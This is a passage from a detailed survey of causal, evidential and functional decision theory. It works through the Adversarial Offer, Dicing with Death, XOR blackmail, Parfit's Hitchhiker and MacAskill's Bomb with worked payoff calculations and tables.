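A causal theorist may reply that rational people can disagree with their later selves. A follower of CDT would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined her, but afterwards she takes both boxes. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT change their minds in the same way after looking inside. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that these changes are defensible, because the causal reasoner has lost her influence over the box and the evidential reasoner's choice is no longer evidence about it. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

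One repair is to have the buyer follow, on Tuesday, whatever policy CDT would have committed her to on Monday. She would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, because a policy of buying nothing is better than opting out. But the seller made his forecast on Sunday, so on Monday CDT also recommends buying a box over buying nothing. The repair therefore replaces a sure loss of 20 cents with an average loss of 25 cents. It can also make her choices depend on trivial earlier decisions. In Newcomb's problem, if she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint and the predictor examines her on Friday, she will one-box on Saturday, whereas she would have taken both boxes if she had not faced the peppermint decision.

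### A buyer who never makes up her mind

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT leads to this loss. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the buyer relies on the beliefs she had before she began to deliberate. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT on which her choice must have the highest expected utility at the moment she makes it, and none of her options does. If she settles on one box, the other looks better, and if she settles on declining, both boxes look full. He concludes that she should stay undecided and let something other than her reasoning break the tie.

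Her result then depends on whether the seller can foresee how she breaks the tie. If he can't, she makes at least 50 cents on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. She also does better than a follower of EDT who declines and gets nothing. If he can foresee it, she loses an average of 25 cents by being evenly undecided, even though each box appears to earn her at least 50. Schwarz thinks she then has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He suggests that not buying is still intuitively better, though he can also understand the view that no option is permitted and none forbidden. In that case, paying the 20 cents would make sense only for someone who expects to buy a box anyway.

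Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box just because the box looked better than declining before the buyer made up her mind. He accepts the arithmetic, however, and at every stage of her deliberation one box is worth at least $1.50, so declining never has the highest causal expected utility. A buyer who walks away therefore breaks Schwarz's rule too, and this more careful version of CDT recommends neither buying nor declining. His suggestion that she had better not buy must come from somewhere else, presumably from what buyers go on to lose. And if the seller can't foresee how the buyer will break the tie between the boxes, his predictions aren't right 75% of the time, so the profit calculated from that accuracy doesn't apply.

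### Tossing a coin for the box

The buyer can get Schwarz's profit openly if she has a fair coin whose result the seller can't predict. At least one box contains $3, so letting the coin choose the box earns her an average of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. EDT recommends the toss. CDT permits it only when she is indifferent between the boxes, because it values the toss at the average of the two boxes, which can't exceed the value of the better one. A buyer who breaks ties alphabetically also follows CDT, and she still loses 25 cents on average. The seller may also be able to keep her from being indifferent by always putting an extra cent in box 1.

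The predictor can also punish randomising. He can't foresee how a coin will land, but he may well foresee that the buyer will toss one to choose a box. If he correctly expects a toss and leaves both boxes empty, she pays $1 for nothing instead of gaining 50 cents on average. She should then decline under EDT. What CDT recommends depends on her beliefs. If she thinks he probably expected a toss, she thinks both boxes are probably empty, and CDT permits declining too.

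The seller can get a follower of CDT to buy again by watching whether she tosses a coin instead of predicting it. If he sees her toss one, he removes the money from both boxes. Tossing now *causes* the boxes to be empty, so CDT values it at −$1 and she won't do it. She is left with the original three options, and the original argument for buying a box applies again.

| What the seller does about coin tosses | Average if she picks a box herself | Average if she tosses | What CDT recommends |
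|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −$0.25 | At least +$0.50 | Buying the box likelier to be full, or tossing if they are equal |
| Leaves both boxes empty if he foresees a toss | −$0.25 | −$1 | Depends on her beliefs |
| Empties both boxes if he sees a toss | −$0.25 | −$1 | Buying a box without tossing |

A defender of CDT could insist that the buyer should always be able to randomise without anyone foreseeing or noticing it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well say that Newcomb's problem can't arise. Some agents can't randomise in this way. For example, if the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its source code, the seller can predict everything it does.

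### Dicing with Death

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed adds a price for the coin. Soares and Levinstein's version is again set in Damascus, but travel to Aleppo is now free. A stranger offers the man a fair coin for $1, and the toss will determine where he goes. Death can foresee whether he will buy the coin, and where he will go if he doesn't, but not how the coin will land.

Let d be his probability that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth $1,000 × d and staying is worth $1,000 × (1 − d), so one of the two is always worth at least $500. The coin is worth $500 − $1 = $499, so he never buys it, whatever the value of d. But men who refuse the coin always die, while those who buy it survive half the time. EDT and FDT both recommend buying it.

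In a post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz answers that the man should again end up undecided, and that the result depends on what Death can foresee. With the same numbers, the averages are:

| What Death can foresee | CDT, if the man stays undecided | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how the man's indecision ends | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
| Only how his indecision ends | $0 | $499 |
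| Both | $0 | $0 |

So CDT does better in two of the four cases, but only because the follower of EDT isn't allowed to use an unpredictable tie-breaker too. If he could choose to use one for free, its expected value under EDT would be $500, and EDT would recommend it.

In Ahmed's own case, Death foresees only how the man's indecision ends. Schwarz concedes that CDT may recommend nothing at all in this case. A man who knows he is undecided expects to die, so every definite choice looks better than indecision. Yet if he is sure he will buy the coin, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo looks $1 better than buying the coin. Schwarz finds this a little awkward, but he thinks it is easier to accept if using the coin means losing his arms. A man confident that he would use the coin would see that he could keep his arms and have the same chance of survival.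 Schwarz adds that deciding to randomise comes first if the unstable options are ranked by how well the man can expect to do in each. That ranking takes into account the evidence each decision provides about where Death will be, which is what Ahmed wanted CDT to do.

Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts Ahmed's calculation but argues that refusing the coin is right. Lu first asks how Death could predict the outcome of the man's deliberation but not of a coin toss. Death can't rely on statistics about the man's past, because he has never been in this situation. A simulation of his reasoning would show Death only that he is evenly undecided. This objection works if chance then settles where he goes, but not if he is like the computer program, since a simulation can copy the tie-breaker too.

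Lu also compares two penalty kicks. The goalkeeper has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar on her hand. If the goalkeeper reads her movements as she shoots, she should use the gadget, and CDT recommends it because it spoils his forecast. If he instead makes his forecast when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would scar her without helping her. Lu thinks Death resembles the goalkeeper in this second case.

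But if the goalkeeper's record holds for kickers who pick a side themselves, they score once in a hundred attempts, while kickers who use the gadget score half the time. This is easy to forget because nobody believes a goalkeeper could do so well with his eyes closed. Lu has the same suspicion about Death. The suspicion is a good reason to doubt that anyone could face such a choice, but it gives someone who does face it no reason to refuse the coin.

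### Whether avoiding these losses means taking one box

The buyer knows that buying a box will be evidence that it is empty, but under CDT she can't use that evidence until she has bought the box. Under EDT she can use it beforehand, and EDT also recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they don't claim that every remedy leads to one-boxing.

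Gallow's rule uses the evidence but still fails here, because it scores each act by comparison with the alternative. Someone who buys a given box does 25 cents worse than if she had declined, while someone who declines does $1.625 worse than if she had bought it. The rule therefore ranks buying either box above declining, and ranks the two boxes equally. Wedgwood's benchmark theory also favors buying. With the average payoff as the benchmark, buying a box scores −0.71 and declining scores −1.08, if the seller's mistakes are split evenly between the other forecasts he could have made.

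Lexical ratificationism, the rule Egan rejected, does better. It takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but in the Adversarial Offer no option is ratifiable, so it follows EDT and declines. It also pays for Ahmed's coin. In fact, it never accepts an average loss in a single choice where walking away is free and always pays exactly $0:

- If an option is ratifiable, it does at least as well as walking away would, given that the agent chooses it. So it averages at least $0.
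- If no option is ratifiable, EDT picks the one with the highest average, which can't be below $0 because walking away is available.

So a theory can avoid voluntary losses in single choices and still take both boxes. Lexical ratificationism does, but it has other drawbacks, such as taking the $5 envelope and leaving $100 behind a door. Its two-boxing also can't be justified by the principle that one should never choose a dominated act, because it chooses one in another of Soares and Levinstein's stories. The man can now also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death finds him there, he will talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to him. Dying on Olympus is then worth $500, and surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, either city would be better for him than Olympus. But Death always forecasts correctly, so he gets $500 on Olympus and nothing in the cities. None of the three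 options is ratifiable, so lexical ratificationism chooses Olympus, as EDT does.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a remedy that does respect dominance. The buyer uses several sets of probabilities instead of one, and judges each act by its lowest expected value across the sets. Suppose one set gives box 1 a 25% chance of being full and box 2 a 75% chance, and the other reverses these figures. Buying either box then has a lowest expected value of −$0.25, so she declines. In Newcomb's problem, if her probabilities that box B is full are 1% and 99%, the lowest expected value is $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she takes both boxes. She would also buy Ahmed's coin, because it is worth $499 wherever Death is, whereas going to either city might mean almost certain death. A drawback is that she may turn down both of two complementary bets, and some philosophers think a rational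 agent should always accept one of them.

Gallow devised a two-stage game in which both of these remedies lose money. Schwarz finds it more puzzling than the Adversarial Offer. The player takes one of three boxes arranged in a circle, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next box around the circle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the one after that, and a debt of $100 in the third. If it expected her to keep her first box, that box is empty and the next holds $100. If it expected her to swap, her first box holds the debt and the next is empty. Either way, the next box is worth $100 more than hers, so swapping seems to gain her $40. Anyone who swaps for this reason ends up $60 poorer, while followers of EDT keep their first box and break even.

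Schwarz replies that the game favours followers of EDT much as Newcomb's problem does, because a causal reasoner's first box really contains a debt. This defence works better here than it would in the Adversarial Offer, because a player who already holds a box has no option that is sure to cost her nothing. If she could leave for free before taking a box, she would do so under lexical ratificationism, because she would know that she was going to swap and that whichever box she took would cost her $60 on average.

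## XOR blackmail and the smoking lesion: where following the evidence costs money

Followers of CDT lose money to the Adversarial Offer because they ignore what their own choice reveals. Followers of EDT always take that evidence into account, which earns them the million in Newcomb's problem but costs them money elsewhere. The standard example is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Skyrms. In this example, smoking doesn't cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it, while only 1% of other people get that cancer. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000.

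If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion and refraining is a sure sign of its absence, the figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem. EDT values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, so it recommends refraining. CDT recommends smoking, because smoking doesn't affect whether the agent has the lesion.

Refraining from smoking doesn't prevent cancer in this problem. If half the population has the lesion, half gets cancer whatever anyone decides, so people average $501,000 if they all smoke and $500,000 if they all refrain. Greene makes the same point in terms of experiments, in which varying the agent's act or her decision theory changes only her pleasure in smoking.

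Gibbard and Harper argued that nobody can consistently take one box and also smoke. In both problems, something already settled determines whether the agent gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the two problems differ even by causal standards. A follower of CDT would sign a contract to take one box if it were offered before the predictor made its forecast, because signing would make a full box more likely. But she would turn down a contract never to smoke, however early it came, because signing wouldn't make her less likely to have the lesion.

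### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that if the lesion makes people smoke, it presumably does so by making them want to, and the agent can notice what she wants. The urge to smoke is already evidence that she has the lesion, and acting on it adds no further evidence. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the felt urge, and Ellery Eells developed a well-known version of it.

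Suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that 90% of people with the lesion feel the urge, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of the people who feel the urge, 80% smoke, and of those who don't, 20% smoke. The lesion affects the choice only through the urge.

| What the agent knows about herself | Chance of cancer if she smokes | Chance of cancer if she refrains | EDT's value for smoking | EDT's value for refraining |
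|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 26.5% | $265,800 | $735,200 |
| She feels the urge | 89.2% | 89.2% | $109,000 | $108,000 |
| She doesn't feel the urge | 10.8% | 10.8% | $893,000 | $892,000 |

Once she knows whether she feels the urge, she learns nothing more about the lesion from her choice. The urge *screens off* the lesion from the choice, so EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

The defence works only if the agent can detect every way the lesion influences her. Suppose it also affects her choice in a way she can't feel. She will then refrain if smoking still raises her probability of having the lesion by more than a tenth of a percentage point, because at these stakes that outweighs the $1,000.

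In fairness to EDT, the original smoking lesion problem is strange. Eells objected that the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that she is also misled. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. For her statistics to be accurate, the people around her would have to decide differently from her without her realising it. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the example.

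The defence can also cost EDT its winnings in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that on Eells's version, the agent takes both boxes as well as smoking. If the predictor relies only on her inclination, and she already knows that inclination, one-boxing gives her no new evidence about what is in the box. She will smoke and still take one box only if the predictor detects something about her that she can't detect before she chooses. A predictor that simulates her reasoning to its last step might do this, because her final choice would still give her new evidence about the box.

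Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples shows that an agent who follows EDT can lose money because of an accurate belief about herself. She may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that a ray had hit her, and she would expect to lose $900 after paying for the check-up, so she takes the $1. Her belief is accurate, because she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her. If she had instead expected to take the $100, that belief would have been just as accurate, and she would have been $99 richer. An evidentialist can fairly ask how a sensible person would come to believe that she almost always takes the $1, but EDT gives someone who already believes it no reason to stop.

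### A truthful letter about termites

In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem in which the agent may know herself perfectly and still lose money. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts whether she would pay if she received a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter only if she has termites or she will pay, but not both. The letter explains this rule. The problem is called XOR blackmail because XOR is short for "exclusive or", the logical term for one or the other but not both.

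If the predictor is never wrong and the letter has arrived, the homeowner can be certain that she has no termites if she pays and that she has them if she refuses. EDT therefore values paying at −$1,000 and refusing at −$1,000,000, so a homeowner who follows EDT pays.

Before the letter arrived, her willingness to pay was no evidence about whether she had termites. The letter creates a correlation because the predictor sends it in only two of the four possible combinations of termites and payment. Similarly, two separate coin tosses are independent, but if an honest witness reports that exactly one coin landed heads, seeing either coin is enough to know the other.

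Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, and compare 10,000 homeowners who would pay with 10,000 who would refuse.

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters received | 9,900 | 100 |
| Average loss among people who get a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Average loss among people who get no letter | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Average loss among everyone | $10,990 | $10,000 |

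Among people who get a letter, those who pay are far better off, but only because payers get letters when their houses are sound and refusers get them when their houses are infested. When people without letters are included, payers and refusers have the same number of infested houses, and the payers have also given the predictor $9.9 million.

The 1% is an illustration, since neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Soares and Levinstein say how common termites are. Soares and Levinstein give a general formula for the two policies, but it counts the $1,000 payment even for payers with termites, who never get a letter and so never pay. At 1%, the formula gives payers an average loss of $11,000, when the correct figure is $10,990. The error doesn't change the verdict, because refusing is better at any probability of termites below 100%.

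A follower of CDT refuses. Because she knows that she refuses, she can infer from the letter that she has termites, but paying wouldn't remove them and would cost her another $1,000. A follower of FDT also refuses, because the output of her decision procedure affects whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites. The follower of CDT thinks that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and still have had termites, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The follower of FDT thinks that if she had paid, no letter would have come.

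The tickle defence does not help here. A homeowner who knows all her own motives, and even knows that she is going to pay, still regards refusing as a sign of termites, because the letter says so and is true. Lexical ratificationism does recommend refusing, since that is the only ratifiable option.

A follower of EDT also pays when the predictor is fallible. Suppose 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is right 99% of the time. A letter then means a 50% chance of termites if she refuses and about a 0.01% chance if she pays, so she pays, which costs her $980 on average. At the same termite rate, she would pay whenever the predictor's accuracy was above about 51.3%.

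Before the predictor makes its forecast, she agrees that refusing is the better policy. She would pay $900 for a contract that bound her to refuse, because she expects to lose $990 by paying later without one. She would then be $900 poorer than a neighbour who ignored both the contract and the letter, whether or not there were termites. Followers of CDT paid 20 cents for the same kind of protection in the Adversarial Offer.

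### Betting after a true announcement

In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) describes an evidential reasoner who loses money betting on baseball. Mary bets repeatedly on games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and she knows that the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Just before each bet, a perfect predictor truthfully tells her whether she will win it.

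If she hears that she will win, EDT values the Yankees bet at $1 and the Red Sox bet at $2. If she hears that she will lose, it values them at −$2 and −$1. So she always bets on the Red Sox, and averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game. Without the announcements, she would bet on the Yankees and average a profit of $0.70. Arntzenius argues that a causal reasoner would keep betting on the Yankees and make that profit, so the argument from riches can also count against EDT.

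Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain'cha rich?”*, reply that the example is subtly incoherent. They draw on the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that someone could coherently believe she influences the past only if she could not find out what had happened independently of what she intends to do. If she could find out, she could try to act against it.

Arntzenius's causal bettor has a similar difficulty. If she is sure that she will bet on the Yankees, and hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Red Sox will win. Causal reasoning then tells her to switch to the Red Sox, but then she would win and the announcement would be false. She averages 70 cents a bet only if she keeps using the original 90% probability that the Yankees will win. This casts doubt on whether CDT recommends the profitable bet, but it doesn't change the calculation of Mary's losses, and anyone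 who always bet on the Yankees would average 70 cents, whatever their reason.

Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. The table separates the bets by what the bettor has heard.

| | Always bets on the Red Sox | Always bets on the Yankees |
|---|---|---|
| Hears that she will win | $2, in 10% of games | $1, in 90% of games |
| Hears that she will lose | −$1, in 90% of games | −$2, in 10% of games |
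| All games | −$0.70 | +$0.70 |

The Red Sox bettor does $1 better after either announcement, but she does worse overall because she hears bad news nine times as often. Schwarz reports that Ahmed, in his own book, judges a choice by what the agent can foresee from her evidence when she makes it. By that standard Mary bets correctly, since she has heard the announcement. The standard also supports the choice of the homeowner who has received a letter. It still favours one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because the agent there doesn't know what is in the box.

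This position is consistent, but it weakens the argument from riches. One-boxers who answer Arntzenius by restricting the comparison to people with the same evidence can no longer appeal just to the fact that one group has more money. Schwarz objects that scoring choices by their expected payoff given the agent's evidence, using ordinary conditional probabilities, only checks whether they conform to EDT. He would hold fixed everything outside the agent's control, which favours two-boxing, but he admits that he can't justify this without assuming his conclusion either.

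Another way to save Mary's money is to restrict the evidence she may use. Commenters on *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, a LessWrong post, suggest that an agent can use information that is independent of her decision or that describes what each option would bring, but not a report that covers only the option she will choose. Mary would then ignore the announcement and bet on the Yankees. Another commenter replies that a prediction can be a good reason to take a coat, even if we don't know which of our possible choices it covers.

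CDT can also lose money on bets. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT recommends Bet 1 because it is $9 better either way and nothing she does now can affect the past. But if her choices have such causes, P is true exactly when she takes Bet 2, so she is certain to lose $1 by taking Bet 1 and would have been certain to win $1 by taking Bet 2. Suzie hears no announcement that would separate the cases, so Ahmed's standard and a simple average both favour EDT.

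### How far the winnings from Newcomb's problem carry over

Agents who follow EDT win the million in Newcomb's problem when the prediction depends on how they decide, but the lesion, the termites and the result of the baseball game don't depend on that. In these cases, how an agent decides affects only what evidence she has, such as whether she gets a letter or which announcement she hears. EDT treats every correlation alike, so its success in Newcomb's problem is a poor guide to how it will do when the fact she cares about is independent of how she decides.

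On average, followers of EDT gain $979,000 more than followers of CDT in a Newcomb problem and lose $990 for each blackmailer who targets them. They therefore come out ahead unless they meet at least 989 blackmailers for every Newcomb predictor. But Newcomb's problem is expensive to stage, whereas a blackmailer needs only a rumour and postage. Blackmailers would therefore have the same reason to seek out followers of EDT as the seller of boxes had to seek out followers of CDT.

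Neither causal nor evidential decision theory dominates the other over a class that contains both Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail. A theory that takes one box, smokes and refuses to pay, as FDT does, would dominate both over a class made up of those two problems and the smoking lesion as first described.

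## Parfit's Hitchhiker and Bomb: choosing by policy and what it costs

An agent who follows FDT takes one box, smokes and refuses to pay the termite blackmailer, because she treats a forecast of her choice differently from a lesion or an infestation. By the same reasoning, she pays for benefits she has already received and, in one imagined case, burns to death to save $100. Critics think that case refutes the theory. Defenders reply that the agent followed the best policy and was extraordinarily unlucky.

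### How FDT compares two options

Yudkowsky and Soares start with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that are both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but they compute the same function, so anyone who imagines the function giving a different answer should imagine both displays changing. Yudkowsky and Soares call this *subjunctive dependence*. What a scribe writes when copying the answer also depends on the function. The calculators' colours aren't linked in this way, even if both are pink, because buying a green one in Paris would leave the one in Tokyo pink.

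A follower of FDT regards her decision as the output of a function whose inputs are her beliefs, her aims and what she has observed. She regards a good predictor as someone who worked out that output beforehand. She then compares her options in four steps:

1. She lists everything that depends on what her procedure outputs in this situation. The list includes her own act, any forecast based on a model of her reasoning, and the effects of both.
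2. She supposes that the procedure outputs the first option, and changes everything on the list to match.
3. She holds everything else fixed and calculates the expected utility of the result.
4. She does the same for each other option and picks the one with the highest figure.

In symbols, she chooses the act a that maximises

FDT: expected utility of a = E(U | do(D(x) = a)).

D(x) is the output of her decision procedure when she has observed x. The word "do" means that she supposes this output is set directly and doesn't treat it as evidence about its causes. CDT can use the same formula with the physical act in place of D(x), which keeps the forecast fixed.

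FDT values both options in Newcomb's problem as EDT does, because the forecast is on the list. The smoking lesion isn't on the list, so supposing that the agent smokes doesn't raise her chance of cancer.

### Paying the driver

FDT earns more than both of its rivals in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

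Once she is in town, paying brings her nothing. Her act can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so CDT recommends keeping the money. EDT agrees, because she already knows that she is safe and paying would only be a sign of being $1,000 poorer. If she knows herself well enough to foresee this, she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves her behind. (An agent who wrongly but sincerely believed that she would pay could get the ride and keep the money.)

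| | Gets the ride | Stays in the desert | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay in town | 99%, losing $1,000 | 1%, losing $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Would refuse in town | 1%, losing nothing | 99%, losing $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

Payers are better off by $979,010 on average, and they do better whenever the driver's accuracy is above about 50.03%. A follower of FDT uses these averages even at the cash machine. If she supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse", she must also suppose that the driver probably foresaw this and left her in the desert. She prefers the payers' average loss of $10,990, so she pays.

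Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker. In their version, the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing that both boxes are full. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest this is because death in the desert is vivid, or because cheating a rescuer seems wrong, and they conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. But if people approve of paying because the agent made a promise, their approval doesn't support FDT either. A CDT agent who valued keeping her word at more than $1,000 would also pay, and so would get the ride.

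### Updateless choice

In the Hitchhiker problem, an agent who follows FDT supposes that the output of her procedure affects the forecast, as in Newcomb's problem. When she calculates her chance of rescue, she also ignores the fact that she has already reached town. An agent can do either of these without the other. The second is called *updateless choice*, which means acting on the policy that was best before any observation.

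If she applied FDT's suppositions only to cases in which she is already in town, refusing would cost her nothing and paying would cost $1,000, so she would refuse. Conversely, updateless EDT chooses the policy that looks best in advance by ordinary conditional probability. It recommends paying the driver, but, like EDT, it also recommends one-boxing when the predictor checks only for a gene that the agent can't detect in herself.

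| | Newcomb's problem, predictor models her reasoning | Newcomb's problem, predictor checks for the gene | Parfit's Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Refuses |
| EDT | One box | One box | Refuses |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Pays |
| FDT's suppositions, with updating | One box | Two boxes | Refuses |
| FDT | One box | Two boxes | Pays |

Yudkowsky and Soares build the second habit into FDT through the x in D(x). An observation changes which output the agent is choosing, from "what I do in the desert" to "what I do in town", but it doesn't change the probabilities in her calculation. (One of their formulas for the transparent boxes conditions on seeing the million, but the calculation below it doesn't. If it did, FDT would recommend taking both boxes.) In the version they prefer, the agent chooses outputs for all possible observations at once. As far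 as they can tell, this makes a difference only in problems with several agents.

Counterfactual mugging is a harder test of updateless choice, because the agent who pays gets nothing in return. A trustworthy predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks her for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay on heads. The coin lands heads, and the predictor explains the setup and asks for the money.

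With a perfect predictor, the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Even a fallible predictor makes paying the better policy if its accuracy is above 50.5%. FDT and updateless EDT therefore recommend paying. CDT and EDT recommend refusing, because the agent knows that the coin landed heads and that she will never see the $10,000.

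Before the toss, followers of CDT and EDT would gladly bind themselves to pay, but afterwards they refuse. A commenter on Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that this isn't inconsistent for a *sophisticated* chooser, who plans by first working out what she will later do. She foresees that she won't pay on heads, so she never makes a plan that she then breaks. She would still replace her theory before the toss if she could. Whether that is a defect depends on whether a theory of rational choice has to recommend its own adoption.

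### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which choosing by policy kills the agent. She must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted that she would take Right. It wrote in a note that it had predicted Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another prediction.

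CDT and EDT recommend Right. To see why FDT recommends Left, let V be the dollar value she puts on avoiding this death, and compare two policies for someone who finds the note:

- If her policy is to take Right, the predictor almost certainly foresees it and plants the bomb, and she pays $100.
- If her policy is to take Left, the predictor almost certainly foresees it and leaves the box empty, and she pays nothing. Once in 10²⁴ cases it errs, and she dies. The expected loss is V/10²⁴.

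Taking Left is the better policy if V/10²⁴ is less than $100, or equivalently if V is less than $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion years of the world's present economic output. People accept far greater risks when they cross a road to save a few dollars, so nearly everybody's V is below this threshold. If 10²⁴ people faced the predictor with a policy of taking Left, about one of them would burn to death and the others would each save $100.

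The calculation assumes that the simulated agent also read the note. If the simulation saw only two boxes, the predictor never examined how the agent responds to the note. The real agent could then take Left without a note and Right when a note warns her of a bomb, and she would almost never pay anything. MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw, but his account of FDT's verdict requires that the simulated agent faced the same choice.

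MacAskill argues that FDT violates *Guaranteed Payoffs*, a principle he thinks any plausible theory should satisfy. It says that when an agent has no uncertainty about the state of the world or what each act would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent in Bomb knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100. MacAskill adds that a similar principle for near-certainty would serve just as well if someone objects that nobody is ever completely certain of an empirical fact.

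FDT also violates Guaranteed Payoffs in milder cases. The hitchhiker at the cash machine and the person whose coin landed heads both know exactly what paying will cost them. Anyone who thinks it rational to pay the driver on financial grounds alone has therefore already given up the principle. A reply on the forum LessWrong similarly describes Bomb as a more contrived relative of Parfit's Hitchhiker, a problem in which FDT wins.

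In the Hitchhiker problem, 99% of agents with the policy of paying get to town, so the person who pays is a typical beneficiary of the policy. In Bomb, someone with the policy of taking Left finds the note only if the predictor has made its one error in 10²⁴. A person can therefore accept the arithmetic behind both policies and still find the one in Bomb harder to follow, since she learns from the note that she is the exception.

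*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) gives an example without this difference. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor that is right 99.9% of the time wakes only the people it predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. FDT recommends cutting off the leg if waking up is worth slightly more to the agent than keeping the leg. Nearly everyone with this policy wakes up, just as nearly everyone who pays in Parfit's Hitchhiker reaches town, but here there is no promise to keep or rescuer to thank. The case therefore better tests whether people accept FDT's reasoning about the Hitchhiker or only agree with its conclusion.

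### Good policies and rational acts

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if one had committed. Making a commitment takes foresight and sometimes money, and agents who follow FDT get the same result without making one. But a causal theorist can approve of the commitment and still reject the later act, as she does in Newcomb's problem.

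Bentham's Bulldog therefore distinguishes a disposition that is good to have from an act that is rational to perform. If a predictor blackmails only people who will give in, it is better to be someone who won't, but it may still be rational for someone already facing the threat to give in. MacAskill borrows a similar distinction from moral philosophy. A rule can be justified by its consequences even when following it on a particular occasion makes things worse, so a theory has to specify whether it evaluates acts, rules, characters or methods of deciding. He complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between these when claiming that FDT gets the most utility.

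In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a blackmailer who demands one dollar to keep a secret that would ruin the victim. The victim is certain that he will never face a similar threat, and the blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

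Schwarz also questions whether FDT earns more. Among people already facing the blackmailer, CDT agents lose a dollar and FDT agents are ruined. FDT agents do better only if we count the threats they never receive. In a reply to a reader, Schwarz says he would compare theories over a wide range of decision problems, however they arose. By that test, CDT generally does better for selfish agents, and Bomb counts against FDT. Greene's experiment, which varies the agent's theory before the predictor makes its forecast, gives the opposite result.

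Schwarz thinks an engineer could also get the benefits of refusing blackmail by building a causal reasoner with different desires. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to surrender will refuse to pay under CDT, so blackmailers will leave him alone. This works for threats and promises that come up often enough to shape what people care about. It gives a purely selfish agent no reason to refuse, and Schwarz's causal reasoner still takes both of Newcomb's boxes.

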